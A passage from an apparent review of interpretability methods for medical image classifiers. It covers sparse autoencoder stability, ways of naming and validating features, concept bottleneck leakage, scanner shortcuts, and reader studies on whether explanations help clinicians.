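Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *CXR-LanIC*, tried to reduce this work by filtering a very large pool of candidate features. They started with a chest X-ray classifier based on BiomedCLIP, a model that links medical images and text. They trained 100 transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict one set of features from another instead of reconstructing their input. Each transcoder had 15,000 entries, giving 1.5 million candidates in total. They kept those that responded consistently,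 were active in some images but not most, and seemed clinically relevant.

Tang and colleagues say they kept about 500 to 1,000 patterns when describing their method, but report 5,000 in their results. Even the smaller range roughly equals or exceeds the 512 features that the transcoders were meant to explain. Each image activates 15 to 30 of the 5,000 patterns, and each diagnosis uses 20 to 50. They had not yet named the patterns or asked radiologists to evaluate the explanations.

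A more serious problem is that the transcoders receive the radiologist's written report as well as the image, and the diagnostic labels come from the same reports. An entry for "pleural effusion" might therefore respond to those words rather than to fluid on the X-ray, and the final classifier could get part of its answer from the text. The entries may describe how reports and images are related, but they can't explain how the original classifier diagnoses from the image alone. They would also be hard to use on a new X-ray before a radiologist had written the report.

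### Different dictionaries from the same data

Sparse autoencoders start training from random numbers, and different starting numbers can produce different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of entries recurred between runs on one language model. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break down a model's features, not a complete list of what the model uses. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports that 21% of entries recurred across three runs on a medical model, but that model processed patient records rather than images.

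The same problem affects image models. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained dictionaries of 2,000 entries on the transformer DINOv2. It paired the entries from different runs as well as possible and averaged the cosine similarity across pairs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Method | Variance explained | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
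| Convex NMF, an older method | 55% | 0.93 |
| Sparse autoencoder with a penalty on activity | 84% | 0.71 |
| Sparse autoencoder with TopK | 90% | 0.54 |
| Relaxed archetypal sparse autoencoder | 89% | 0.93 |

The last method requires every dictionary entry to stay close to a weighted average of real feature vectors, so training can't place entries in arbitrary directions. This made the dictionary much more repeatable, and reconstruction was almost as accurate.

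In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the instability to the encoder. In the example with findings A and B, the encoder gave each entry an activity of 0.5 when the correct value was 1. If training adjusts the dictionary to fit such errors, different runs may adjust it differently. The researchers therefore dropped the encoder and searched for the best activities separately for each image, which takes more computation. Across two image transformers and two language models, the similarity between runs averaged 0.84, about 18% higher than the average of six existing methods but only 2% higher than the best of them. The improvement over the best existing method was larger for the activities, whose correlation between runs was 13% higher.

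Larger dictionaries tend to be less repeatable. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found matches in a second run for 92% of entries in a dictionary of 512, but only 55% in a dictionary of 32,768. Enlarging a dictionary to give each finding its own entry may therefore make its entries less reliable.

An unstable entry can still be meaningful. One run might return spiculation and density, while another returns their sum and difference. The individual entries wouldn't match, but both pairs would contain the same information. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence that unstable entries reflected a small set of directions that recurred as a group, even though each run divided the group differently. The stable entries contained most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction.

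The prostate study fits this explanation. Zafeiriou and colleagues built a map of each gland structure by adding up its linked entries, then repeated the process seven times, including three times with newly trained dictionaries. The AUC changed by less than 0.01 for five maps, but ranged from 0.72 to 0.86 for comedonecrosis, a pattern of dead tissue inside glands. The pathologists' outlines guided every run, so this stability may not extend to dictionaries trained without labels.

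### Do the results apply to convolutional networks?

Most of the evidence on stability comes from transformers, as do the prostate, brain MRI and chest X-ray results. The method works equally well with a CNN, because a sparse autoencoder needs only a list of numbers as input. *SALVE* (2025) applied it to the 512 pooled features of a ResNet-18 and to a transformer. Gorton and Nakka instead trained their dictionaries on the features at single positions. Pooling averages features across the whole image, so a pooled vector probably needs more active entries than the features at one position.

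Fel and colleagues also tested ResNet50, and the results suggest that a standard dictionary may miss much of what a CNN's decision layer uses. For each ImageNet class, they compared the decision layer's weights with the most similar dictionary entry. The average similarity was between 0.23 and 0.33 with TopK, depending on dictionary size, and about 0.62 with the relaxed archetypal version. A low score means that no single entry closely matches what the classifier adds up for that class. The dictionary may still contain the information, because a class can depend on several entries at once.

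Medical datasets make the problem harder. The encoder and decoder for the mammography CNN contain about 67 million weights, while the public dataset in that study has about 20,000 images from 5,000 patients. Each image supplies many positions to train on, but these are far from independent. Nakka trained a single dictionary and reused it throughout, so we don't know how many of its 16,384 entries, including the one for the background, would reappear in a second run.

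## Attaching clinical names to features and testing the names

A selected feature, or an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, has only a number until someone establishes which finding it tracks. Some researchers have asked experts to name features, compared features with existing measurements, or had other models write descriptions. Others build the names into the network from the start. Few studies have tested whether the resulting names hold for new images.

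### Names from experts

Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018), in *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, fine-tuned four networks pretrained on ImageNet to recognise cancer in patches of mammograms. Two breast radiologists and a medical physicist, all co-authors, then looked at the patches that most strongly activated each of 134 features. The training labels recorded only whether cancer was present, yet some features responded to spiculated masses, calcifications or distorted tissue. Others mixed masses with calcifications or had no clear connection with cancer. The paper doesn't report how many features fell into each group, so we can't tell from it how common it is for a feature to match a single clinical finding.

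In *DeepMiner*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018) went on to use such names to explain individual predictions. Their ResNet-152 classified patches as normal, benign or malignant, with AUCs of 0.84, 0.80 and 0.87. Its last convolutional layer has 2,048 features, too many to label by hand, so they ranked the features by influence, defined as a feature's highest value in the image times its weight for the class. For each class they took the 20 features that were most often influential. They showed these 60 features to a radiologist and a medical physicist, who between them named 45.

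The 60 features don't cover everything that matters to a prediction. They made up 76% of the eight most influential features per image for the malignant class, 70% for the benign class and 59% for the normal class. Even if the experts had named all 60, two or three of the top eight would typically have had no name. Ranking by influence can also miss a finding that the network spreads over many nearly identical features.

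The standard for counting a feature as named was low, because a name from either expert was enough. If each expert could name half of the features, independently of the other, 75% of the features (1 − 0.5²) would be named by at least one expert, the same share as in the study, but only 25% would be named by both. Wu and colleagues don't report how often the experts agreed that a feature was nameable, or whether they chose the same name.

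To explain a prediction, they looked up the names of its most influential features. They then compared these names with the radiologists' original reports, using a score that averages the similarity between words. The score was 0.627 for the most influential feature and 0.533 for the top eight. These figures are hard to interpret without the score for names picked at random. A wrong name could score well because phrases about mammograms share much of their vocabulary, and because the method treats words as similar if they occur in similar contexts, as "benign" and "malignant" do.

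One example from Wu and colleagues shows how a name can mislead. The network mistook a benign mass for cancer, and the feature that contributed most to the error was one the experts had named calcified vessels, a benign sign. Wu and colleagues present this as insight into the network's error, but the name may be incomplete, and the feature may also respond to something more common in cancer.

### Correlation with known measurements

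Comparing features with existing measurements depends less on an expert's impression. Paul, Schabath and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Deep Features Using Radiologist-Defined Semantic Features and Traditional Quantitative Features*, compared the features of two networks with radiologists' descriptions and handcrafted measurements of lung nodules. They concluded that these could explain 26 features of one network and 12 of the other. The radiologists' descriptions included whether a nodule was attached to the lining of the lung and whether its surface had a concave cut. Matching a feature to one of these descriptions gives it a clinical meaning, but matching it to a texture formula only links it to another number without a clinical name.

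As with feature selection, searching for features that match clinical findings produces some matches by chance, so a match has to be replicated in other patients. If we compare 2,048 features with ten findings in 100 patients, the largest of the 20,480 correlations would typically be about 0.4 even if every feature were unrelated to every finding.

In *Rad-VLSM*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on 559 breast ultrasound images of cancer or sclerosing adenosis, a benign condition. The strongest correlation between the network's most discriminative features and the leading handcrafted texture measures was about 0.52, which they took as evidence that the network encodes meaningful clinical characteristics. But at that correlation, the texture measure explains only 27% (0.52²) of the feature's variance. Predicting the feature from the texture measure would make the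 typical error only 15% smaller than always guessing the feature's average.

Texture measures are also only loosely related to what radiologists describe. *Associations between radiologist-defined semantic and automatically computed radiomic features* (Yip, Liu and colleagues, 2017) compared 57 handcrafted features with radiologists' scores for 258 lung tumours. For the six findings scored on a graded scale, the absolute correlations ranged from 0.002 to 0.65. Even a formula for how spherical a tumour is correlated at only −0.57 with the radiologists' score for irregular contours.

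We can't name a feature by following a chain of correlations. Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.52 with a texture measure, and the texture measure has a correlation of 0.65 with a clinical finding. The correlation between the feature and the finding could be anything from −0.31 to 0.99. If the texture measure is the only link between them, that correlation is 0.52 × 0.65 = 0.34.

A modest correlation between a feature and clinicians' scores doesn't rule out a name either, because the scores are imprecise. Yip and colleagues point out that their radiologists had only four grades for contour, while the formula gives a continuous value. If two readings of the same finding correlate at 0.7 and their errors are independent, even a perfect measurement of the finding would correlate with either reading at only √0.7 ≈ 0.84.

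### Finding a direction for each measurement

A finding may be spread over many features, so comparing it with one feature at a time can miss it. Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Concept attribution*, instead looked for the combination of features that best predicts a measurement. If f(x) is the feature vector for image x and c(x) is the measurement, such as the average size of the cell nuclei, they fit

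c(x) = v · f(x) + error

The weights v, scaled to length 1, are the regression concept vector. R² is the share of the measurement's variance that the combination predicts in new images, and it shows how well the layer represents the measurement. For handwritten digits, replacing a real measurement with random numbers gave an R² of zero or less, as expected.

A high R² shows that the features contain the information, but not that the classifier uses it. Suppose feature 1 is density plus spiculation, and feature 2 is density minus spiculation, plus a constant to keep it positive. The difference between the two features determines spiculation exactly, so R² is 1. But if the decision layer gives both features a weight of 1, spiculation cancels out and the score depends only on density.

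Graziani and colleagues therefore also calculated how much the network's output changes when the features move a small step along v. In the decision layer, this sensitivity is v · w, where w is the vector of weights. In the example, v is (0.71, −0.71) and w is (1, 1), so the sensitivity is zero.

The method was applied to a ResNet-101 that detects breast cancer in tissue patches with 92% accuracy. The measurements came from 300 separate patches in which people had outlined the nuclei. The relevance score in the table is R² times the average sensitivity, divided by the standard deviation of the sensitivity, then rescaled so that the largest absolute value is 1.

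| Measurement of the nuclei | R² in the deepest layer tested | Relevance to the tumour prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Texture: contrast | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Texture: uniformity | 0.70 | −0.53 |
| Texture: correlation between neighbouring pixels | 0.64 | −1.00 |

The layer represents nuclear area almost as well as it represents the last texture measure, but area has a tenth of the relevance. Moving towards larger nuclei raised the tumour prediction in only 34% of images, although abnormal nuclei are one of the signs pathologists grade. Two other measurements, nuclear elongation and a count related to nuclear topology, were so hard to predict that the researchers dropped them.

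Their second example gives another reason to be cautious about R². They studied a network that grades retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies, from maps of the blood vessels. The R² for average vessel diameter was 0.76 in the deepest layer tested, but already 0.72 in the first. Vessel width is easy to work out from such a map, so the high R² is weak evidence of what the network learned. The images also came only from healthy eyes and eyes with severe disease, so a combination of features that merely separated these two groups would partly predict any measurement that differs between them.

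### Names written by another model

Experts can't inspect thousands of dictionary entries, so Wesp and colleagues used MedGemma, a model that processes medical images and text, to name some of theirs. They chose the 100 entries from each dictionary whose most activating images were most consistent in the organs they showed. For each entry, they gave MedGemma five of these images, along with details such as the type of scan, the body region and the patient's age and sex, and it wrote a description.

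A separate run of MedGemma used the same images to rank five descriptions, the true one and four from other entries. It ranked the true one first for 83 of 100 entries from the DINOv3 dictionary and 70 of 100 from the BiomedParse dictionary, compared with 20 expected by chance.

This is weak evidence that the names are clinically correct. Both runs used the same model, so they probably share its mistakes about what an image shows. The judge also saw the same images the descriptions were based on, so the test checks whether a description fits those images, not whether it predicts what else activates the entry. Because the four alternatives came from randomly chosen entries, the judge could often pick the true description from the body region or type of scan alone. If an entry responded to a scanner artefact that appeared mainly in abdominal CT scans, the incorrect description "CT scan of the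 abdomen" would still rank first.

The scores are also weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary, since the 100 entries were the most consistent of up to 8,192. The scans contained no diseased cases, so names for signs of disease remain untested. Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step.

The researchers also tried a more demanding test on a single request, for abdominal CT scans of an elderly patient. A language model picked entries whose names matched the request, and the researchers retrieved images that activated those entries. The images retrieved with the DINOv3 entries were abdominal scans, but those retrieved with the BiomedParse entries were chest scans. One request isn't enough to measure how reliable the names are, but this kind of test can expose a wrong name.

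### Choosing the names in advance

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named findings, such as spiculation and density, so no one has to name its features afterwards. It then calculates the diagnosis from those predictions alone. If a clinician sees that the model has misjudged a margin, they can correct that value and recalculate the diagnosis.

The main drawback is the labelling work. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes concept-based methods as requiring more annotation work in exchange for explanations that clinicians can audit directly. *Vision-Language Model-Based Semantic-Guided Imaging Biomarker for Lung Nodule Malignancy Prediction* similarly describes models that use radiologists' descriptions as easier to interpret but hard to scale. Labelling ten findings in each of 10,000 images, at five seconds per label, would take about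 139 hours, and a second reader would double that. The list of findings may also omit a sign that matters.

Even with good labels, the model can pass unnamed information through the named values, which researchers call leakage. Suppose it gives spiculation a value of 0.98 in cancers and 0.92 in spiculated benign masses. A clinician would read both as "spiculated". But if the decision layer gives spiculation a weight of 50, the difference of 0.06 changes the score by 3, enough to raise the probability of cancer from 0.18 to 0.82. Training the two stages together encourages leakage, because any information in the values that improves the diagnosis lowers the diagnostic loss, whether or not it matches the name. Rounding each value to 0 or 1 would prevent the leakage in this example, but it would also discard real uncertainty about the finding.

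Khan, Khan and Mahapatra (2026), in *MedCORE*, avoid the cost of labelling findings in each image. Their model builds on BiomedCLIP and uses five criteria per task. For skin lesions, these are asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variation, dermoscopic structures and vascular patterns. For each criterion, the model learns where to look in the image and summarises what it finds there as a vector. It then blends the five vectors with one another and calculates the diagnosis as

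scores = Σₖ uₖ W vₖ

Here vₖ is the blended vector for criterion k, W is a set of weights shared by all criteria, and uₖ is larger for criteria the model treats as more reliable.

This design leaves a lot of room for leakage. MedCORE passes on a whole vector for each finding, where a concept bottleneck passes on one number, so the border vector can carry much more than whether the border is irregular. Blending also adds information about the other criteria to that vector, so it could contribute strongly to a diagnosis because of the lesion's colour.

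The link between the vectors and their names is weak too. Each criterion has one short text description that is the same for every image, such as "irregular, asymmetric border with notching" for the border. The loss, as Khan and colleagues write it, rewards the border vector for matching this description better than it matches the other four, even when the mole is smooth and round. This trains the model to match each vector to its criterion, but not to detect whether the sign is present.

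The table gives the F1 averaged over all classes and then over three tasks: skin lesions, breast ultrasound and diabetic retinopathy.

| Model | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| MedCORE | 87.0% |
| MedCORE without the text descriptions | 85.6% |
| Fine-tuned BiomedCLIP, without criteria | 83.9% |
| MedCORE with one overall vector instead of five criteria | 83.6% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 82.1% |

The model still outperforms the concept bottleneck by 3.5 percentage points without the descriptions, which are all that tie the five vectors to their names. Most of its advantage therefore doesn't depend on the clinical meaning of the criteria, and some may come from unnamed information that a bottleneck would block. Khan and colleagues leave expert-validated labels for the criteria to future work. For retinopathy, they could start sooner by checking whether the microaneurysm vector changes with the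 number of microaneurysms, because their dataset already includes annotations of the typical lesions.

### What a correct name should predict

If a feature tracks spiculation, a clinician should be able to use that name to predict the feature's value in images that were not used to choose the name and that cover the feature's whole range. Suppose a feature is active in 200 of 1,000 mammograms, and 100 of the 1,000 show spiculation. The 20 strongest activations are all spiculated masses, but only 45 of the other 180 are. Someone who looked only at the top 20 would think the name was perfect. Over all activations, it is correct in 65 of 200 cases, or 33%, and the feature is inactive in 35 of the 100 mammograms that show spiculation. The weak activations matter to the diagnosis because the decision layer adds them to the score in the same way as the strong ones.

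Different clinicians should also arrive at the same name without seeing the diagnosis or one another's answers. Raw agreement can be misleading, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two clinicians each call 75% of features nameable, and they agree on whether a feature is nameable for 70% of the features. By chance they would agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%, so κ is only 0.2. They may also agree that a feature is nameable but give it different names. If one says "spiculation" and the other says "irregular shape", the feature has no settled meaning.

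Agreement still doesn't prove that the name is correct, because two signs that usually occur together can mislead every reader in the same way. To separate them, we have to change one sign and leave the rest of the image alone. Here is how a supposed spiculation feature might respond:

| Change to the image | Change in the feature |
|---|---|
| Add spicules to a smooth mass | +2.0 |
| Make the mass denser | +0.1 |
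| Add a thin wire marker on the skin | +1.8 |

The first two results support the name, but the third shows that the feature responds to thin bright lines in general. The same test shows how much of the classifier's response an explanation covers. If the feature's weight is 1.5, adding the spicules raises its contribution by 3.0. If the whole score rises by 7.0, other features account for the remaining 4.0, and an explanation based only on this feature leaves out more than half of the effect.

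The red tint that Dreyer and colleagues added to skin images was a simple test of this kind.

### Image editing with physicians

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used image editing to study five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. Two of these were smartphone apps. The final version of the study appeared as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). They worked as follows:

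1. Train a generative model for each classifier and each of two image collections. It produces two versions of a photograph, one that the classifier considers benign and one that it considers malignant, and learns to change only what affects the classifier's output.
2. Discard pairs with visible artefacts, and pairs in which the classifier's answer did not change as intended.
3. Show the remaining pairs, thousands of images in all, to two dermatologists in random order. Working independently and blinded, they say which image looks more like melanoma and list the differences.

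For all five classifiers, the dermatologists noted a difference in lesion darkness in most pairs. Four of the classifiers consistently treated darker lesions as more suspicious, as dermatologists do. The fifth did the reverse on images taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument), a type of image it had not been trained on. The classifiers also responded to the surrounding skin, including its texture, hair, brown spots and pinkness. For one classifier, the dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness in 42% of pairs. Heatmaps would probably not have shown this, because pinkness often affects the whole image.

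DeGrave and colleagues then tested pinkness directly by shifting the colours of 20,260 images. Making images pinker shifted one classifier's predictions towards benign and another's towards malignant, in line with the dermatologists' observations. This is much stronger evidence than a name alone, because they changed a single property and the predictions moved in the expected direction. But they could do this only for colour because, they noted, existing techniques couldn't reliably change most other attributes, such as an irregular pigment network, without altering something else.

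The study explains whole classifiers rather than individual features. One could adapt its method by training the generative model to raise or lower a single feature and asking clinicians what changed. They might still overlook a subtle change that has a large effect on the feature, so the number of pairs in which they notice a difference is only a rough guide to how much an attribute matters.

Image editing has become more realistic since then. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* found that radiologists rarely detected synthetic chest X-rays when viewing them one at a time. It warns that someone could turn their own normal X-ray into a plausible diseased one. *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* gave medical students and doctors pairs of X-rays from the same patient, one real and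 one edited to show a different condition, such as pneumonia instead of fluid around the lung.

However, even a realistic edit can change more than the intended finding. Adding fluid around the lung might also alter the outline of the heart or the contrast of the whole image. The editing software might also leave faint traces that a radiologist can't see but a feature responds to. One way to check for such traces is to run the original image through the same software without requesting any change, and measure how much the feature's value changes.

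## What a small feature set changes in clinical use

Clinicians need time to check whether a feature's name fits new images, so a hospital can do this for ten features but not for 2,048. It also becomes manageable to test each feature separately on three scanners and in four age groups, which takes 70 checks for ten features and more than 14,000 for the whole layer. However, each of the ten features has more influence on the diagnosis, which is dangerous if one of them is a shortcut.

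### How a short list can depend on a shortcut

Suppose 99 disease features are noisy copies of the diagnosis, like the 2,000 in the earlier example, and another feature records which of two scanners took the image. Hospital A sends most of its sicker patients to one scanner, so the scanner alone gives the right diagnosis for 90% of patients. At hospital B, the scanner says nothing about the diagnosis. Half the patients at each hospital have the disease. The table compares three classifiers that weight their features in the best way for hospital A:

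| Features used | Accuracy at hospital A | Accuracy at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| 99 disease features and the scanner | over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 9 disease features and the scanner | 93% | 72% |
| 10 disease features | 85% | 85% |

A search for the ten best features at hospital A would include the one that identifies the scanner, because it raises accuracy there from 85% to 93%. The harm appears only at hospital B. When the scanner feature favors the wrong diagnosis, 99 disease features almost always outweigh it, but nine do so only 46% of the time.

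A long list of features offers less protection against a shortcut if the layer contains many copies of that shortcut. Feature selection can sometimes remove a shortcut, which may be why some pruned retinal networks did better on a second dataset.

In a similar, well-known case, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a CNN to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*). About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. The CNN's AUC was 0.931 on new images from these two systems but 0.815 at a third. Ranking patients from the first two systems by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

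A shortcut can also be too subtle to notice. In *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 381 images from FIVES, a public collection of retinal photographs. The visible disc of retina had a radius of about 990 to 996 pixels in most healthy eyes and about 975 to 985 in eyes with glaucoma or diabetic retinopathy. The difference probably came from the camera or image processing. When they cropped all the images to the same region, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 80.6% for RETFound, a transformer pretrained on 1.6 million retinal images, and from 79.8% to 72.4% for ResNet-50. Cropping also removed a little real retina, so the shortcut may not explain the whole drop.

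When software painted over the signs of disease it could find outside the vessels, RETFound's accuracy fell only from 80.6% to 80.3%. Giving the background of every image the same colour, contrast and brightness lowered it to 68.2%. RETFound therefore seems to have relied more on the general look of the retina than on individual lesions. But the software may have missed some lesions, and disease can also change the retina's general look.

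### Measuring known findings directly

Instead of choosing among learned features, developers can measure things that they already understand. Li and colleagues divided each retina into rings around the optic disc, where the vessels enter the eye. In each ring they measured properties of the vessels such as width, branching and colour, and a simple linear classifier turned these into a diagnosis. The table compares its accuracy with that of networks whose features came from pretraining:

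| Test | Images | Vessel measurements | RETFound | Best other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRF | 45 | 91.1% | 91.1% | 86.7% |
| FIVES, cropped | 381 | 72.4% | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| SUSTech-SYSU | 1,016 | 89.6% | 94.6% | 96.4% |
| Trained on FIVES, tested on HRF | 45 | 77.8% | 33.3% | 35.6% |

The networks did better on the two larger datasets but failed in the last row, where the images came from a different source. HRF has three equally common classes, so guessing would give 33.3% accuracy. RETFound's F1 of 0.167 is the score a model would get by giving every image the same diagnosis.

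This comparison favours the vessel measurements in two ways. The networks' features stayed frozen, though training the networks on images from several cameras might have helped, and the vessel method used outlines drawn by experts in this test. With only 45 images, the 95% confidence interval for the vessel method's accuracy runs from 64% to 88%.

Still, the test shows one advantage of knowing what each feature measures. Li and colleagues saw that raw colour values differed between the two datasets, so they left those features out. They kept one colour-based measure, an estimate of oxygen in the blood, but used only its variation within each image. Nobody could make such a choice for 768 unnamed features. However, Li and colleagues made theirs after comparing both datasets, so the test was not completely blind.

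Even a classifier that measures findings directly would, in routine use, need a neural network to outline the vessels. On HRF, accuracy was 100% with expert outlines and between 80.0% and 91.1% with three automatic methods. A clinician can at least check an outline by eye, which is much easier than checking a feature vector.

In mammography, Antonijevic and Vidakovic (2026), in *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography*, compared 203 handcrafted features with the 2,048 features of a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on photographs. Their features came from wavelets, filters that measure how much detail an image contains at each scale and in each direction. The 308 patients had two types of image: a low-energy image, which resembles an ordinary mammogram, and a contrast image that highlights where an injected dye collects. Both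 sets of features went into the same kind of classifier, with the same division of patients. These are the AUCs for separating normal from malignant cases, where a patient's score is the highest score of any of her images:

| Images used | Wavelets, per patient | ResNet-50, per patient | Wavelets, per image | ResNet-50, per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-energy | 0.855 | 0.814 | 0.823 | 0.833 |
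| Contrast | 0.874 | 0.888 | 0.827 | 0.874 |
| Both | 0.883 | 0.881 | 0.806 | 0.858 |

Wavelets and ResNet-50 did not differ significantly per patient, but the confidence intervals extend about 0.05 on either side, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. ResNet-50 scored higher on single images in every row, and fine-tuning it might have widened the gap. Both methods were weak at the harder task of separating benign from malignant cases, with per-patient AUCs of 0.713 for wavelets and 0.746 for ResNet-50 on the contrast images.

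Antonijevic and Vidakovic also recorded how often the classifier chose each wavelet feature across 50 fits. On low-energy images, nearly every fit used certain features that measure how consistently lines and edges are oriented. Fits on contrast images almost never used them and relied more on how concentrated the bright detail was. This consistency is encouraging, although any two training sets in the same round of cross-validation shared three-quarters of their patients. The researchers link the first group of features to spiculation and distorted tissue based on what the formulas measure, but Yip and colleagues found that formulas of this general kind often match radiologists' scores only loosely.

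The researchers avoided one likely shortcut before training. The images came from two mammography machines, and if one had scanned more of the cancers, a classifier could have learned to recognise the machine. They therefore discarded the 126 images from the second machine. As a result, we don't know how well the classifier works on images from any other machine.

Learned features are worth using when they remain more accurate on patients from elsewhere, or when nobody can measure the relevant signs reliably. On SUSTech-SYSU, the best network misclassified about 37 of 1,016 images, compared with about 106 for the vessel measurements. The network may be more accurate because it detects bleeding and other signs of retinopathy that lie outside the vessels. But all the images came from the same dataset, so a hospital should ask for the same comparison on images from another source before accepting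 features that nobody can interpret.

### What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Wrong advice can mislead even experienced clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. An explanation would be most useful if it helped radiologists notice wrong suggestions.

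Few studies have tested what a small feature set changes in clinical use. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In 37 of them, the explanations scored the importance of parts of the input, usually as a heatmap, while six used named concepts. The median study had only ten clinicians. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, but improved safety in only two of the six that tested it. Those two used explanations designed to make clinicians reconsider, for example by presenting the case for opposing diagnoses.

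The more reliable heatmap studies in the review suggest that most of the benefit comes from the prediction itself. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps, but the last increase was not significant. In an emergency department, 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses when they received predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps, although the model was accurate.

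Explanations may also fail to expose a shortcut. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A deliberately biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. That figure alone doesn't show that the explanations added to the loss, because the biased predictions could account for all of it.

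Named findings have produced somewhat better results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 skin lesions, half of them melanomas. They first saw the images with only the AI's diagnosis. Later they saw the same images with the diagnosis, a named sign of melanoma or of a harmless mole, and the region where the AI had found it. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, or less than half an additional correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Everyone received the explanations in the second phase, so familiarity with the task or the images may have contributed to the gain.

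The study provides little evidence about whether the explanations were faithful. The network predicts the diagnosis and the named signs in two separate output layers, so the diagnosis doesn't depend on the signs shown to the dermatologist.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested explanations that compare parts of an image with similar parts of training images. Nine sonographers and a doctor estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with the model's estimate and 14.3 days with both the estimate and the explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not significant, and some participants did worse. Explanations made the participants slightly more confident but had no significant effect on how closely they followed the model. They followed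 it 73% of the time with explanations, although the model's average error was only 9.4 days.

Supporting evidence can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model. When they were initially wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they judged that a citation supported it, and 34% otherwise. When they were initially right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 35% of the time if they judged the citation supportive, and 92% otherwise. Physicians who found an answer convincing may also have judged its citation more favorably, so the citation may not have caused the whole difference. A list of features carries a similar risk, because "spiculation: +3.0" looks like evidence even if the feature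 was responding to a wire.

Clinicians can also correct the findings in a concept bottleneck model. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) simulated this by replacing every wrong finding with the true one, which raised the AUC by 0.011 for breast masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. These gains are a best case, since real clinicians don't know which findings are wrong and may introduce errors.

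None of these experiments gave clinicians a short list of features selected from a network, with each feature's contribution to the score. One study in the review by Ud Din and colleagues came close by using concept relevance propagation, which can trace a prediction through individual features. Clinicians found such concept-based explanations more clinically relevant than heatmaps, but that preference doesn't show that the explanations help them catch errors.

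### Interpretable models or more validation?

Rudin would avoid the problem by not using black boxes that need explaining. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) summarises the proposal as a rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. In the retinal results, whether a black box is justified under this rule depends on where we measure accuracy. There would be a case for using one on SUSTech-SYSU, but the vessel measurements were far more accurate on images from another source.

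A ten-feature classifier meets Rudin's standard only to the extent that the features' names accurately describe what they measure, because the feature values still come from learned filters.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) respond to the weaknesses of explanations by recommending rigorous validation, both on patients like the developer's own and elsewhere, as a more direct way to make medical AI safe. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism is poorly understood, because trials have shown that they work. In the reader studies, predictions helped clinicians much more than explanations did, which supports this position.

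*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) argues that even rigorous validation can't prevent a loss of control over AI systems. Validation also covers only the conditions in the test data. If every test hospital marks its images the same way, a classifier that relies on the marks will pass. A new scanner can also change the images after validation.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, argue that an explanation can be useful without reproducing what the model computed. They cite an experiment in which radiologists found lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with heatmaps than with predictions alone. They also point out that doctors' explanations of their own judgements are often inaccurate and biased. To limit overreliance, they suggest making clinicians decide before they see the AI's advice. However, the neurosurgeons'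 results show that we can't assume heatmaps will help. An approximate explanation is also poorly suited to finding shortcuts, because it could leave out the shortcut itself.

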